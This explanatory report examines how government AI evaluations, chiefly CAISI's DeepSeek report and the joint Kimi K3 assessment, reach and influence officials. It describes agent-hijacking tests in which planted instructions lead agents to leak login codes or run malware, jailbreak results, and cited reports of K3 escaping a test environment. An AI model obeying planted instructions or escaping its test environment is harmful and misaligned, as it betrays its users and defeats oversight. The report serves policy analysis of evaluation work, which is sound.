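# How government AI evaluation reports reach and influence decision-makers

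## What is a government AI evaluation report, and what counts as influence?

A government AI evaluation report gives the results of a public body's tests of what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Britain and the United States set up bodies for this work in 2023. Their reports go to people who build, buy or regulate AI models or prepare for their misuse, but the bodies can seldom require those people to act. A report therefore matters only if someone with power receives, understands and uses it. This process is called uptake, and it can fail at any of the three steps.

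### What an evaluator does with a model

Much of the work consists of capability tests and safeguard tests. In a capability test, the evaluator gives the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, fixing a bug or planning an experiment, and counts the successes. In a safeguard test, the evaluator tries to make the model do something its developer trained it to refuse, usually with a jailbreak, which is a way of wording or presenting a request so that the model doesn't refuse it.

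Safeguards interfere with capability tests because a refusal is scored the same as an inability. Developers therefore often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency. CAISI is NIST's AI-testing centre. When CAISI assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in August 2026, it likewise ran the closed American models in the comparison with their system-level safeguards off.

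The discussion below relies heavily on one safeguard test, which measures agent hijacking. An AI agent is a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser. NIST defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, to divert it from its user's task. CAISI has measured this with AgentDojo, a framework by researchers at ETH Zurich. NIST describes AgentDojo as four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel, Slack and banking) with simulated tools. The evaluator counts how often the agent does what the attacker wanted.

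Evaluators also look at effects on society, such as manipulation and bias, and at loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) included both in the institute's first list of priorities.

How a finding can be used depends on when the model is tested. Before release, the developer can still fix the model or hold it back, but the evaluator can test it only if the developer grants access. After release, the evaluator can test what the public uses, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download and test it without permission.

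Neither kind of test can show that a model is safe. The evaluator may have tried too little, and the UK government warned from the start that evaluators could underestimate what a system can do. Scores can also be too high. NIST reports that CAISI's staff once realised agents had found a solution to a task in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in a configuration file where someone had accidentally left it.

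### Who tests, and what they can compel

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. It has no power to block their release. The UK government wrote in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

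The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST, which is in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of national-security risks and assessing adversaries' systems. The list includes no power to demand a model or stop a release. In May 2026 the centre still lacked permanent legal standing because Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would have granted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Without that standing, the current administration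 or a new one could close it.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and require access to the model so that the Office can evaluate it. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can call on the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how well they work.

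In London and Washington, then, someone other than the evaluator has to act on a finding. Suppose an evaluator finds that agents built on a certain model obey instructions hidden in emails. The developer can retrain the model, and a government buyer can refuse to install it. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has worked with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, on how to evaluate AI systems. A security agency can warn power grid operators or plan for attackers who will use hidden instructions. Regulators can ask whether a bank that deploys such an agent is meeting its existing duties. Ministers can shift money or policy, and legislators can ban such agents. These people need different facts from the same test at different times, and most of them will never open the technical annex.

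They also do not all see the same documents. Anyone can read a published evaluation. In a contracted evaluation, a government pays an outside organisation to do the work and may publish the result or keep it private. Only readers with a security clearance can see classified work, which includes both secret tests of models and classified intelligence assessments. An intelligence assessment is an intelligence service's analytic judgement, and may draw on intercepted messages, human sources and much else besides tests.

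One body can produce several of these. CAISI published reports on Chinese models, but its 2026 agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Only part of CAISI's output was ever public, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing evaluations.

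### One report: CAISI on DeepSeek, September 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose R1 model surprised the industry in January 2025 with strong performance at a low training cost. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI released the first such report on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others CAISI had built privately with universities and other agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines rather than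 using the company's online service.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking tasks. On security the gaps were wider still. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely than those on frontier American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. Some of the underlying scores, the first from NIST and the rest from Ticong:

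| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered under a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Hijacked agent tried to send out two-factor login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Cybench hacking tasks solved | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Software repairs completed on SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 63–67% |
| Answers in line with misleading Chinese Communist Party claims | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese (V3.1) | 2–3% |

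NIST described the last result as "four times as many" misleading narratives, which is fair but more alarming than the percentages. The measure also depends on the questions. When CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2, with a larger question set, NIST (2025) warned readers not to compare the new scores with DeepSeek's.

The cost finding was the surprising one, since DeepSeek's selling point was its price. Across 13 performance benchmarks, GPT-5-mini did about as well as the best DeepSeek model and cost 35% less on average. MeriTalk, a trade publication for government technology, reversed the comparison and reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more. If GPT-5-mini costs 35% less, DeepSeek costs about 54% more. The error is small, but it appeared within one step of the source.

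In passages that MeriTalk quotes, CAISI called the results preliminary, acknowledged that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", and wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said without qualification that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His statement appears in the second paragraph of the press release, well above the numbers.

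The hijacking result supports the word "dangerous" for someone who builds an agent on DeepSeek's weights and lets it read email from strangers. The hijacked agents sent phishing messages and ran malware, though only in simulation. The jailbreak result supports a different worry, that malicious users will get help they should not get, and it has little bearing on an office that uses the model to summarise its own files. CAISI tested local copies, so neither result shows whether DeepSeek's hosted service sends users' data to China, which is what most people fear about Chinese software.

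Hartford makes this point forcefully in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, where he calls the report a hit piece. He builds uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the matter. Some of his charges go too far. For example, he complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open. He is right, however, that the report gives no evidence of backdoors or stolen data, and that talk of "national security" blurs the difference between the risks of running a model locally and those of sending prompts to a server in China.

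The word "foreign" is much broader than the evidence supports, because CAISI tested one developer from one country and its results don't apply to French or Korean models. The evidence doesn't support "relying" either, because dependence concerns what happens when a supplier raises prices, cuts off access or falls behind, and none of the benchmarks measured that.

The 2025 report's cost finding gave some support to the word "shortsighted", but only for a while. In April 2026, CAISI tested a newer DeepSeek model, V4, against GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it on cost. NIST reported that DeepSeek was now cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. V4 lagged the leading American models in capability by about eight months. An official who remembered from the 2025 report that "DeepSeek costs more" was therefore out of date within seven months, although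 the general lesson that list price is a poor guide to the cost of finished work still held.

### What counts as influence

Lutnick plainly used the report, but it may not have influenced him. Studies of how officials use research offer some vocabulary for this difference, much of it going back to the American sociologist Carol Weiss. In a 1977 article quoted by Carrie Conaway, Weiss argued that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise the common picture of an official who has a question, looks for evidence, weighs it and decides. They consider it too linear and too focused on one person with one study.

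The usual scheme distinguishes three kinds of use, which are enough for most purposes. In instrumental use, a finding directly changes a particular decision. In conceptual use, it changes how officials understand a problem without deciding any one case. In symbolic use, people cite it to support a position they already hold. The scheme simplifies a 1979 article in which Weiss identified seven meanings of "use" and complained that the whole concept was confused.

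The DeepSeek report can illustrate all of them, though the examples for the first two are hypothetical. It would have instrumental use if an agency about to install an email assistant built on R1-0528 picked another model because its security officer had read the hijacking result. It would have conceptual use if a purchasing official who had always compared AI products by price per word read the cost section and started asking every supplier what a completed task costs. She might keep asking long after the report was forgotten, so conceptual use could easily be the more valuable of the two.

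Some decision-makers do use reports symbolically, to support a position they already hold. When CAISI's report on DeepSeek came out, Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, said in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) that he hoped it would "encourage more bipartisan support" for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The House text of the ban, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1121* (2025), is dated 7 February 2025 and lists LaHood among its first sponsors, so he had made up his mind almost eight months before CAISI published the report.

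Symbolic use only partly deserves its bad reputation. If LaHood had used the report to persuade a doubtful colleague to sign on, his use of the finding would have been symbolic and hers instrumental.

### Why influence is hard to prove

*Climbing the Ladder*, an article on research use by Réjean Landry and colleagues, describes a tradition in which instrumental use means that a study led people to make decisions they would not have made otherwise. This is hard to establish because nobody can observe what people would have decided if CAISI had published nothing.

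A decision that cites a report was not necessarily influenced by it. Suppose a federal agency had banned DeepSeek in October 2025 and cited CAISI's evaluation. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* records that NASA and the US Navy had told their staff not to use DeepSeek months earlier, without a CAISI evaluation. An agency that was going to follow them anyway would cite the report too, since officials defend their decisions with whatever authority is available. Policy concerns can also lead to the report itself. The White House ordered CAISI to study Chinese models because it already regarded them as a problem, so a policy that agrees with the report may stem from the same concern.

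The opposite error is to assume that an evaluator who can't point to any effects had no influence. Conceptual use leaves almost no written record, and no announcement follows when a finding persuades a minister to drop a bad idea.

Better evidence of influence takes work to get. The most useful is a record of what the decision-maker intended before the finding arrived. If LaHood had opposed the ban in August and sponsored it in October, his remark to Axios would be stronger evidence that the report influenced him. Similarly, new sponsors who had turned the bill down before the report would be far better evidence than existing sponsors who quote it. Internal documents can show such a change directly, as when a purchasing rule has two dated drafts and an email containing the test result was sent between them. For a developer, the best evidence is a safeguard that differs between the version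 the government tested and the version released to the public, along with some sign that the company had not already planned the fix. Testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, because the evaluator wants credit and the developer may want to look cooperative.

One could look for influence beyond a single case by comparing how agencies treated two Chinese models of similar strength and popularity, only one of which CAISI had evaluated. Any difference would still need to be interpreted cautiously, because CAISI did not choose models at random. It tested the ones Washington was already worried about, which agencies would have been quickest to ban even without an evaluation.

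## How does a test result get from the evaluator to someone who can act on it?

A government AI evaluation normally goes through six steps. Evaluators run the test and draft a report, colleagues review it, someone senior clears it for release, the institute circulates it, and a recipient decides what to do. At every step, somebody can delay the finding, cut it down or stop it. The order isn't fixed, and an evaluator who finds a serious flaw may call the developer the same day, before anyone has drafted anything.

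### Who can hold up a finding

The developer of a closed model can prevent a test from happening, even if it has a voluntary agreement with CAISI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI had such agreements by May 2026. Testing is also limited by CAISI's budget, which is about $15 million for 2026 according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so someone has to choose which models are worth testing.

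Testing an agent produces long logs of everything it tried, which the evaluators reduce in their draft report to some percentages and a passage on limitations. Few readers could use the logs, so this mostly helps them. But a reader would need the logs to tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because it ran out of time.

Colleagues then check the draft for mistakes, such as the Cybench solution left in a configuration file. A developer that gave the institute access to an unreleased model may also see the draft, depending on their agreement. A joint report needs the consent of both institutes. A delay at this stage may mean that a reviewer caught an error or that a manager wanted softer wording, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

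Political influence is most visible when reports are cleared for release. CAISI's reports go out under the Commerce Department's authority, so the department's leadership or the White House can hold them. In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. The Wall Street Journal broke the story from unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing and working with other agencies, so the pause affected public access to its findings rather than access within government.

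The pause lasted only briefly, if at all, for Chinese models. An assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 by CAISI (2026) includes market figures from 17 July, and a joint report with UK AISI followed on 23 July. Officials can also approve results on some subjects for publication and not others. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), the committee's ranking member, Ro Khanna, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. The AI Action Plan called for CAISI to publish such work "as appropriate", which leaves considerable discretion over what to release.

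After clearance, someone still has to choose the recipients. The executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, as Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, noted in a 2026 letter. Under that rule, the government could complete and use an assessment without sharing it with the company able to fix the flaw.

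Finally, a decision can stall at the top after lower-level officials have agreed to it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. It is unclear whether the panel had used CAISI's findings, but a better test would not have removed the diplomatic objection.

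### What each route carries and loses

The same finding can go to several audiences at once, and each gets a different version. Suppose an evaluator discovers a jailbreak that makes a model write working attacks on web browsers.

A private report to the developer can include every detail, including the exact prompts, the model's replies and the conditions under which the trick works, so the developer's engineers can reproduce the problem and fix it before release. No other route gets as much detail to people as able to use it. But a private report puts no outside pressure on the developer. If the developer does nothing, or fixes only the prompts it was shown, the public won't know, and rival developers with the same flaw won't hear of it. Sometimes the developer later mentions some of the findings in a system card, the document it publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. According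 to Transformer, the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is some evidence that the British reports carried more weight with the companies, but it isn't conclusive, because developers write these documents and choose whom to credit.

A briefing to a minister or cabinet secretary has to be far shorter. The evaluator briefs the head of the institute, who briefs department officials, who write the page that the minister reads. That page leaves out the prompts and probably the error bars. It gives a judgement ("this model can help attackers, and its safeguards don't stop it") and perhaps a recommendation. The minister can spend money or change policy in response, but is also getting advice from everyone else who wants something. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before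 the US government restricted access to Mythos and Fable in 2026. Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers were fighting over.

Security agencies can receive the attack itself, because their staff have clearances and a reason to study it. They can also combine it with what they know about real attackers, which the evaluator usually can't do. The American channel is the TRAINS taskforce, which the US institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies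 work with the UK institute, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

Because results sent by this route are secret, outside experts can't check the work and buyers can't use it. An agency also needs enough people to act on the results it receives. CISA, which is supposed to warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute.

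Publication reaches people the evaluator has never met, including legislators, regulators, corporate buyers and reporters. A published report has to leave out the working attack, because criminals could use it, and publication depends on clearance more than any other route does. The evaluator also loses control of the emphasis, as MeriTalk's reversed cost figure showed. But a public finding can slowly gain force in a way that a private one can't. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy in the State Department's technology office and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the mechanism in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. NIST can't make its guidance binding, but others can adopt it. Its document SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive government information, began as guidance and is now a condition of defence contracts. A published method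 for measuring agent hijacking could end up in contracts the same way.

Exchanges with allied institutes mainly cover methods, which the United States and nine other governments share through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In joint testing, a second team can catch the first team's errors, and Remler argues that Beijing would find joint results harder to dismiss as American protectionism. But both governments must clear a joint report, so either can block it, and it may include only what both are willing to say.

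### DeepSeek-R1: eight months from release to report

The CAISI report on DeepSeek from September 2025, discussed above, may have had a long prehistory. In August 2026 Remler wrote in Just Security that while he was at the State Department he saw CAISI test R1 within a week of its release. The results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months, he wrote, because its leadership could not make up its mind. His account fits into the public record like this:

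| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; a new US administration takes office |
| Late January | The US AI Safety Institute, the future CAISI, tests R1 (Remler's account) |
| Following months | Commerce holds the results (Remler's account) |
| June | The institute becomes CAISI |
| July | The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models |
| 1 August | Seven senators ask Commerce to evaluate R1 |
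| 30 September | CAISI publishes its report on R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 |

Remler was in a position to know that the test had happened, but he worked in a different department and may have known less about why Commerce held the results. He also wants the government to publish faster, and the story helps his case. In *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), he proposed that Commerce publish an assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release and send classified parts to other agencies within 96 hours. He also wrote that all three assessments Commerce had released by then came out weeks or months after the technical work was finished. Because that claim also comes from Remler, it doesn't corroborate the R1 story.

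In their letter (Senator Young's office, 2025), the seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to "identify and evaluate any potential backdoors or vulnerabilities" in models such as R1, and asked how he planned to use CAISI. They mentioned no existing test, but this is only limited evidence. If Commerce had been holding a test for six months, it apparently hadn't told the senators, but they would have written the same letter if there had been no test.

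The dates of the other two assessments cast some doubt on a general pattern of obstruction. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it that month and published the results on 12 December. The published page gives the number of downloads a month after release, so CAISI was still adding data within a week of publication. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and published on 1 May. Both sets of results could have waited weeks for publication, but not months, so if the R1 results did wait months, they were the exception.

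Part of the R1 delay may also have come from indecision in a new administration rather than a decision to bury the finding. The administration took office on the day DeepSeek released the model, and Lutnick only became secretary a month later. A newly arrived political appointee might well take a while to decide what an institute that his predecessors built around "safety" is for.

The comparison CAISI published in September included GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1, both released in August 2025, so it was more than what CAISI had written in January. Whatever Commerce was holding in February must have been smaller and rougher, but it clearly would have been useful to some readers. Microsoft announced that it would host R1 in the same month that DeepSeek released it, and like NASA and the US Navy, it had to decide without a government test. By the time the report came out, DeepSeek had replaced R1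 with newer models.

Even then, the senators got only part of what they wanted, because the report did not cover their first question, which was about Americans' data going to servers in China.

### Kimi K3: seven days from release to report

In July 2026 the two institutes showed that the whole chain can run much faster.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 as a hosted service |
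| By 20 July | CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigns after three months |
| 23 July | UK AISI and CAISI publish a joint assessment |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights; AI companies publish a letter defending open-weight models |
| 13 August | Khanna cites the assessment in questions to Lutnick |
| 19 November | A US rule on overseas computing power takes effect |

The institutes published their results before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the model's weights. Neither government could stop the release, but companies considering hosting the model and security teams expecting attackers to download it had a few days' notice.

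The evaluators gained this speed partly by testing less. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattack skills, and only some of those, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the evaluators could run. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is based on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

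K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at such tasks, scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged about 76%. The worst outcome for a victim is that the attacker can run any code on the machine. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

The institutes also had K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks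 when someone directs it to and has already given it access.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models were tested without the system-level safeguards that their public versions have, so a criminal choosing among publicly available models would be comparing K3, which will try to help, with stronger models that often refuse. Officials in Washington can use the gap in raw ability to judge how far ahead American developers are. That gap is much less useful to the manager of a small company's network than the fact that a model anyone can download once broke into a network like theirs.

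Readers picked up different parts of the findings. The next day's headline, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), was about the gap. A week after the release, Semafor's column *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* made a similar point without crediting the institutes. It judged that Chinese open models didn't yet seem capable of much damage, though hackers might find them valuable. In his letter, Khanna quoted the finding on safeguards but didn't mention the gap. He also cited reports that K3 had escaped from a test environment, and asked Lutnick how the department would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models.

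Khanna's letter is the clearest documented use of the assessment by someone in office. In it, he requested answers by 1 September but made no decision. He also used the assessment to support his complaint that CAISI lacks a permanent director, which he had other reasons for making.

The administration did threaten action. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table", according to Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI*. But his complaint was about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, also alleged distillation and said that Moonshot had used restricted chips. The joint assessment has no bearing on either charge. Meanwhile, 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, according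 to another Just Security article, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them.

The rule that took effect in November could hurt Moonshot badly. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that it requires licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, and that some existing suppliers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a source who said Moonshot's next flagship might slip to the middle of 2027. Neither outlet connects the rule with the assessment. The officials who wrote the rule wanted to close a way around chip controls, and had reason to do so whatever K3 scored on ExploitBench.

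The assessment may have had its effect by calming people down. An official who feared that K3 matched the best American models at hacking would have learned within a week that it didn't, and might have quietly dropped a plan for emergency measures.

### What officials do when a finding arrives

Nobody has run an experiment on how officials respond to AI evaluations, but economists have run good experiments on how officials respond to other research. In those experiments, research influenced officials' beliefs more than their actions.

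For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, they offered mayors and other local officials the results of studies on early-childhood programmes. The officials were willing to pay for the results, valued studies with larger samples more highly, and changed their estimates when they learned the findings. On average, they had no preference between studies from rich and poor countries.

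The other experiment measured what municipalities did. The researchers chose mayors at random and told them about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, they checked which municipalities were sending such letters. Informing the mayor raised the chance that a municipality did so by 10 percentage points, or about a third. This is instrumental use in the strict sense, because the randomly chosen comparison group shows what would have happened without the information. The effect is modest for a cheap policy that brings in money, and most of the informed mayors did not adopt it.

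*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to things like letters and emails to residents. Officials in these cities hardly needed to be told the results, and they couldn't object that the evidence came from somewhere else, because the trials involved their own residents. The cities later adopted the tested change in 27% of cases.

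The cities adopted a change 67% of the time when the trial had altered a message they were already sending, but only 12% of the time when it had introduced a new one. This mattered most to whether a city kept a change, while the strength of the evidence did little to predict it. The economists attribute the gap mainly to inertia. A city that already posts a water bill every month only has to keep the better wording, whereas a new postcard needs a budget, a person to send it and a reason to remember it next year.

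Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how results change beliefs, the step before action. They recruited policymakers, practitioners and researchers, largely at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, asked them to predict a development programme's effect, showed them results and asked again. Participants changed their estimates more when the results were better than they expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, so imprecise results moved them almost as much as precise ones. This is in slight tension with the Brazilian officials' preference for large samples, but both findings can be true, because someone can know that a larger study is better and still misjudge how much to trust a small one.

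All three studies begin after the official has received the finding, so they provide no evidence about results that Commerce is still holding. In R1's case, the whole problem was that Commerce was still holding the result.

The Brazilian result probably carries over best where the recipient controls the remedy and the remedy is cheap. A developer's security team that receives a working jailbreak a month before launch is in a better position than the mayors were, because the flaw is in its own product. A minister who receives the K3 assessment is in a much worse one. The evaluators recommended no action, several departments share the authority to act, and the industry is lobbying against restrictions. Tax letters also go on working from year to year, whereas the finding on DeepSeek's costs had gone out of date within seven months. Ten percentage points would be an optimistic guess for a public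 report of that kind. (The mayors were also told in person, which reviews of research use often find helpful.)

The American result about existing messages probably also applies to routine government business. An agency that already runs a security check on new software can add a hijacking test to it, much as a city can reword a bill. An agency with no such check has to create one, find staff and defend the delay to the people waiting for the software. If the result does carry over, CAISI would do more to get a hijacking score used by fitting it to a form that purchasing officers already fill in than by making it more precise. This is an untested inference from city mailings. It is also a poor guide to decisions at the top, where officials hold back for reasons other than inertia. For example, the administration had a completed decision on DeepSeek and chose not to carry it out.

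The K3 result of one success in ten attempts suggests a 10% chance, but with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If officials neglect such ranges as Vivalt and Coville's participants did, they will treat 10% as a precise figure. It is harder to predict whether they would also lean towards the good news, because officials may disagree about which news is good. One who worries about hackers would be glad that K3 trails the American models, while one who has argued for restrictions on Chinese AI may be glad that the safeguards failed.

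## Why have some assessment bodies gained influence and others lost it?

The experiments with mayors and city officials tested how people respond to a result, and offer less guidance on how people respond to the organisation behind it. An assessment body's job is to tell decision-makers what is known, and how surely, without deciding for them. Such bodies have fared very differently even when their staff were equally competent. In 1995 Congress stopped funding one whose work even its critics praised. Federal agencies carry out about three-quarters of what another recommends.

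### Relevance, credibility and fairness

The best-known explanation comes from research on environmental science. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) argued that scientific work is more likely to affect action when its users find it salient, credible and legitimate, all three together. An assessment is salient if it bears on a choice its users face and arrives before they make it. It is credible if they trust the technical work behind it. It is legitimate if the process seems to them to have considered everyone's interests and not been rigged against anyone.

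The group built the theory from cases. One paper, by Cash, Clark, Alcock and others, covers water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries. *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of how scientists warn the public about eruptions, reports that the 2003 article drew on more than 30 cases. In a 2006 book, *Global Environmental Assessments*, Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson stressed that these qualities are judgements by an audience, so the same report can satisfy some readers and not others. CAISI's DeepSeek report, for instance, could be relevant to a federal purchasing officer and credible to a security engineer, but a Chinese official could still call it unfair because the White House ordered the study and an American agency chose the questions.

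Improving one quality of a report often damages another. More testing and review make a report more credible but delay it. The US government's acid rain programme of the 1980s spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars on research, but its final assessment came out in 1991, a year after Congress had rewritten the Clean Air Act to deal with acid rain. By contrast, the two institutes published their results on Kimi K3 within a week by testing less.

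Making a report more relevant to one decision-maker can also make it seem less fair to others. A report is most useful to a minister when it answers the minister's question in the minister's terms, but an opponent may then see it as the minister's report. Involving affected groups in the work makes it look fairer to them, though scientists may suspect that the groups bargained over the findings.

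Sometimes the qualities increase together. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* recommends joint fact-finding, in which the people who will use the research help produce it. Farmers who help measure an aquifer know things about their wells that the hydrologists don't, and they are less likely to dismiss the result.

The theory that credibility explains use becomes circular if the only evidence that officials found a report credible is that they used it. A proper test needs evidence of what the audience thought before anyone knew the outcome. The Office of Technology Assessment is a good test case because members of Congress put their opinions of it on the record over 20 years.

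### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because its members felt outmatched by the executive branch. The agencies that proposed a new weapon or power plant also supplied the experts who testified about it. OTA was meant to give Congress its own account of a technology's likely benefits and harms.

*The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) describes a structure designed to keep either party from capturing the office. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, set the office's policy, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss him early. Committee chairs could request studies for themselves or for the senior minority member. The board could also request studies, and the director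 could start one after consulting the board.

OTA was small. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, but for its last decade Congress capped its staff at 143, so it relied heavily on contractors and outside panels. It produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. In them, OTA set out policy options with the arguments for and against each, but did not recommend any. Jon Peha, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon quoted by the Congressional Research Service, thought many members wanted this because they disliked being told what to do.

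OTA struggled from the start to balance relevance and independence. Its second director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, thought it should do more than carry out committees' requests, so he drew up OTA's own list of priorities, from space technology to productivity. *Office of Technology Assessment*, an encyclopedia article, judges that this was truer to the original idea of an early-warning service but neglected OTA's other purpose of serving Congress. Early critics thought OTA wrote too many short analyses, while later ones thought it wrote too many long studies and neglected what committees needed.

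### Why Congress closed it

In 1995 Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress for the first time in 40 years, and they ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The decision has three main explanations, each with some evidence.

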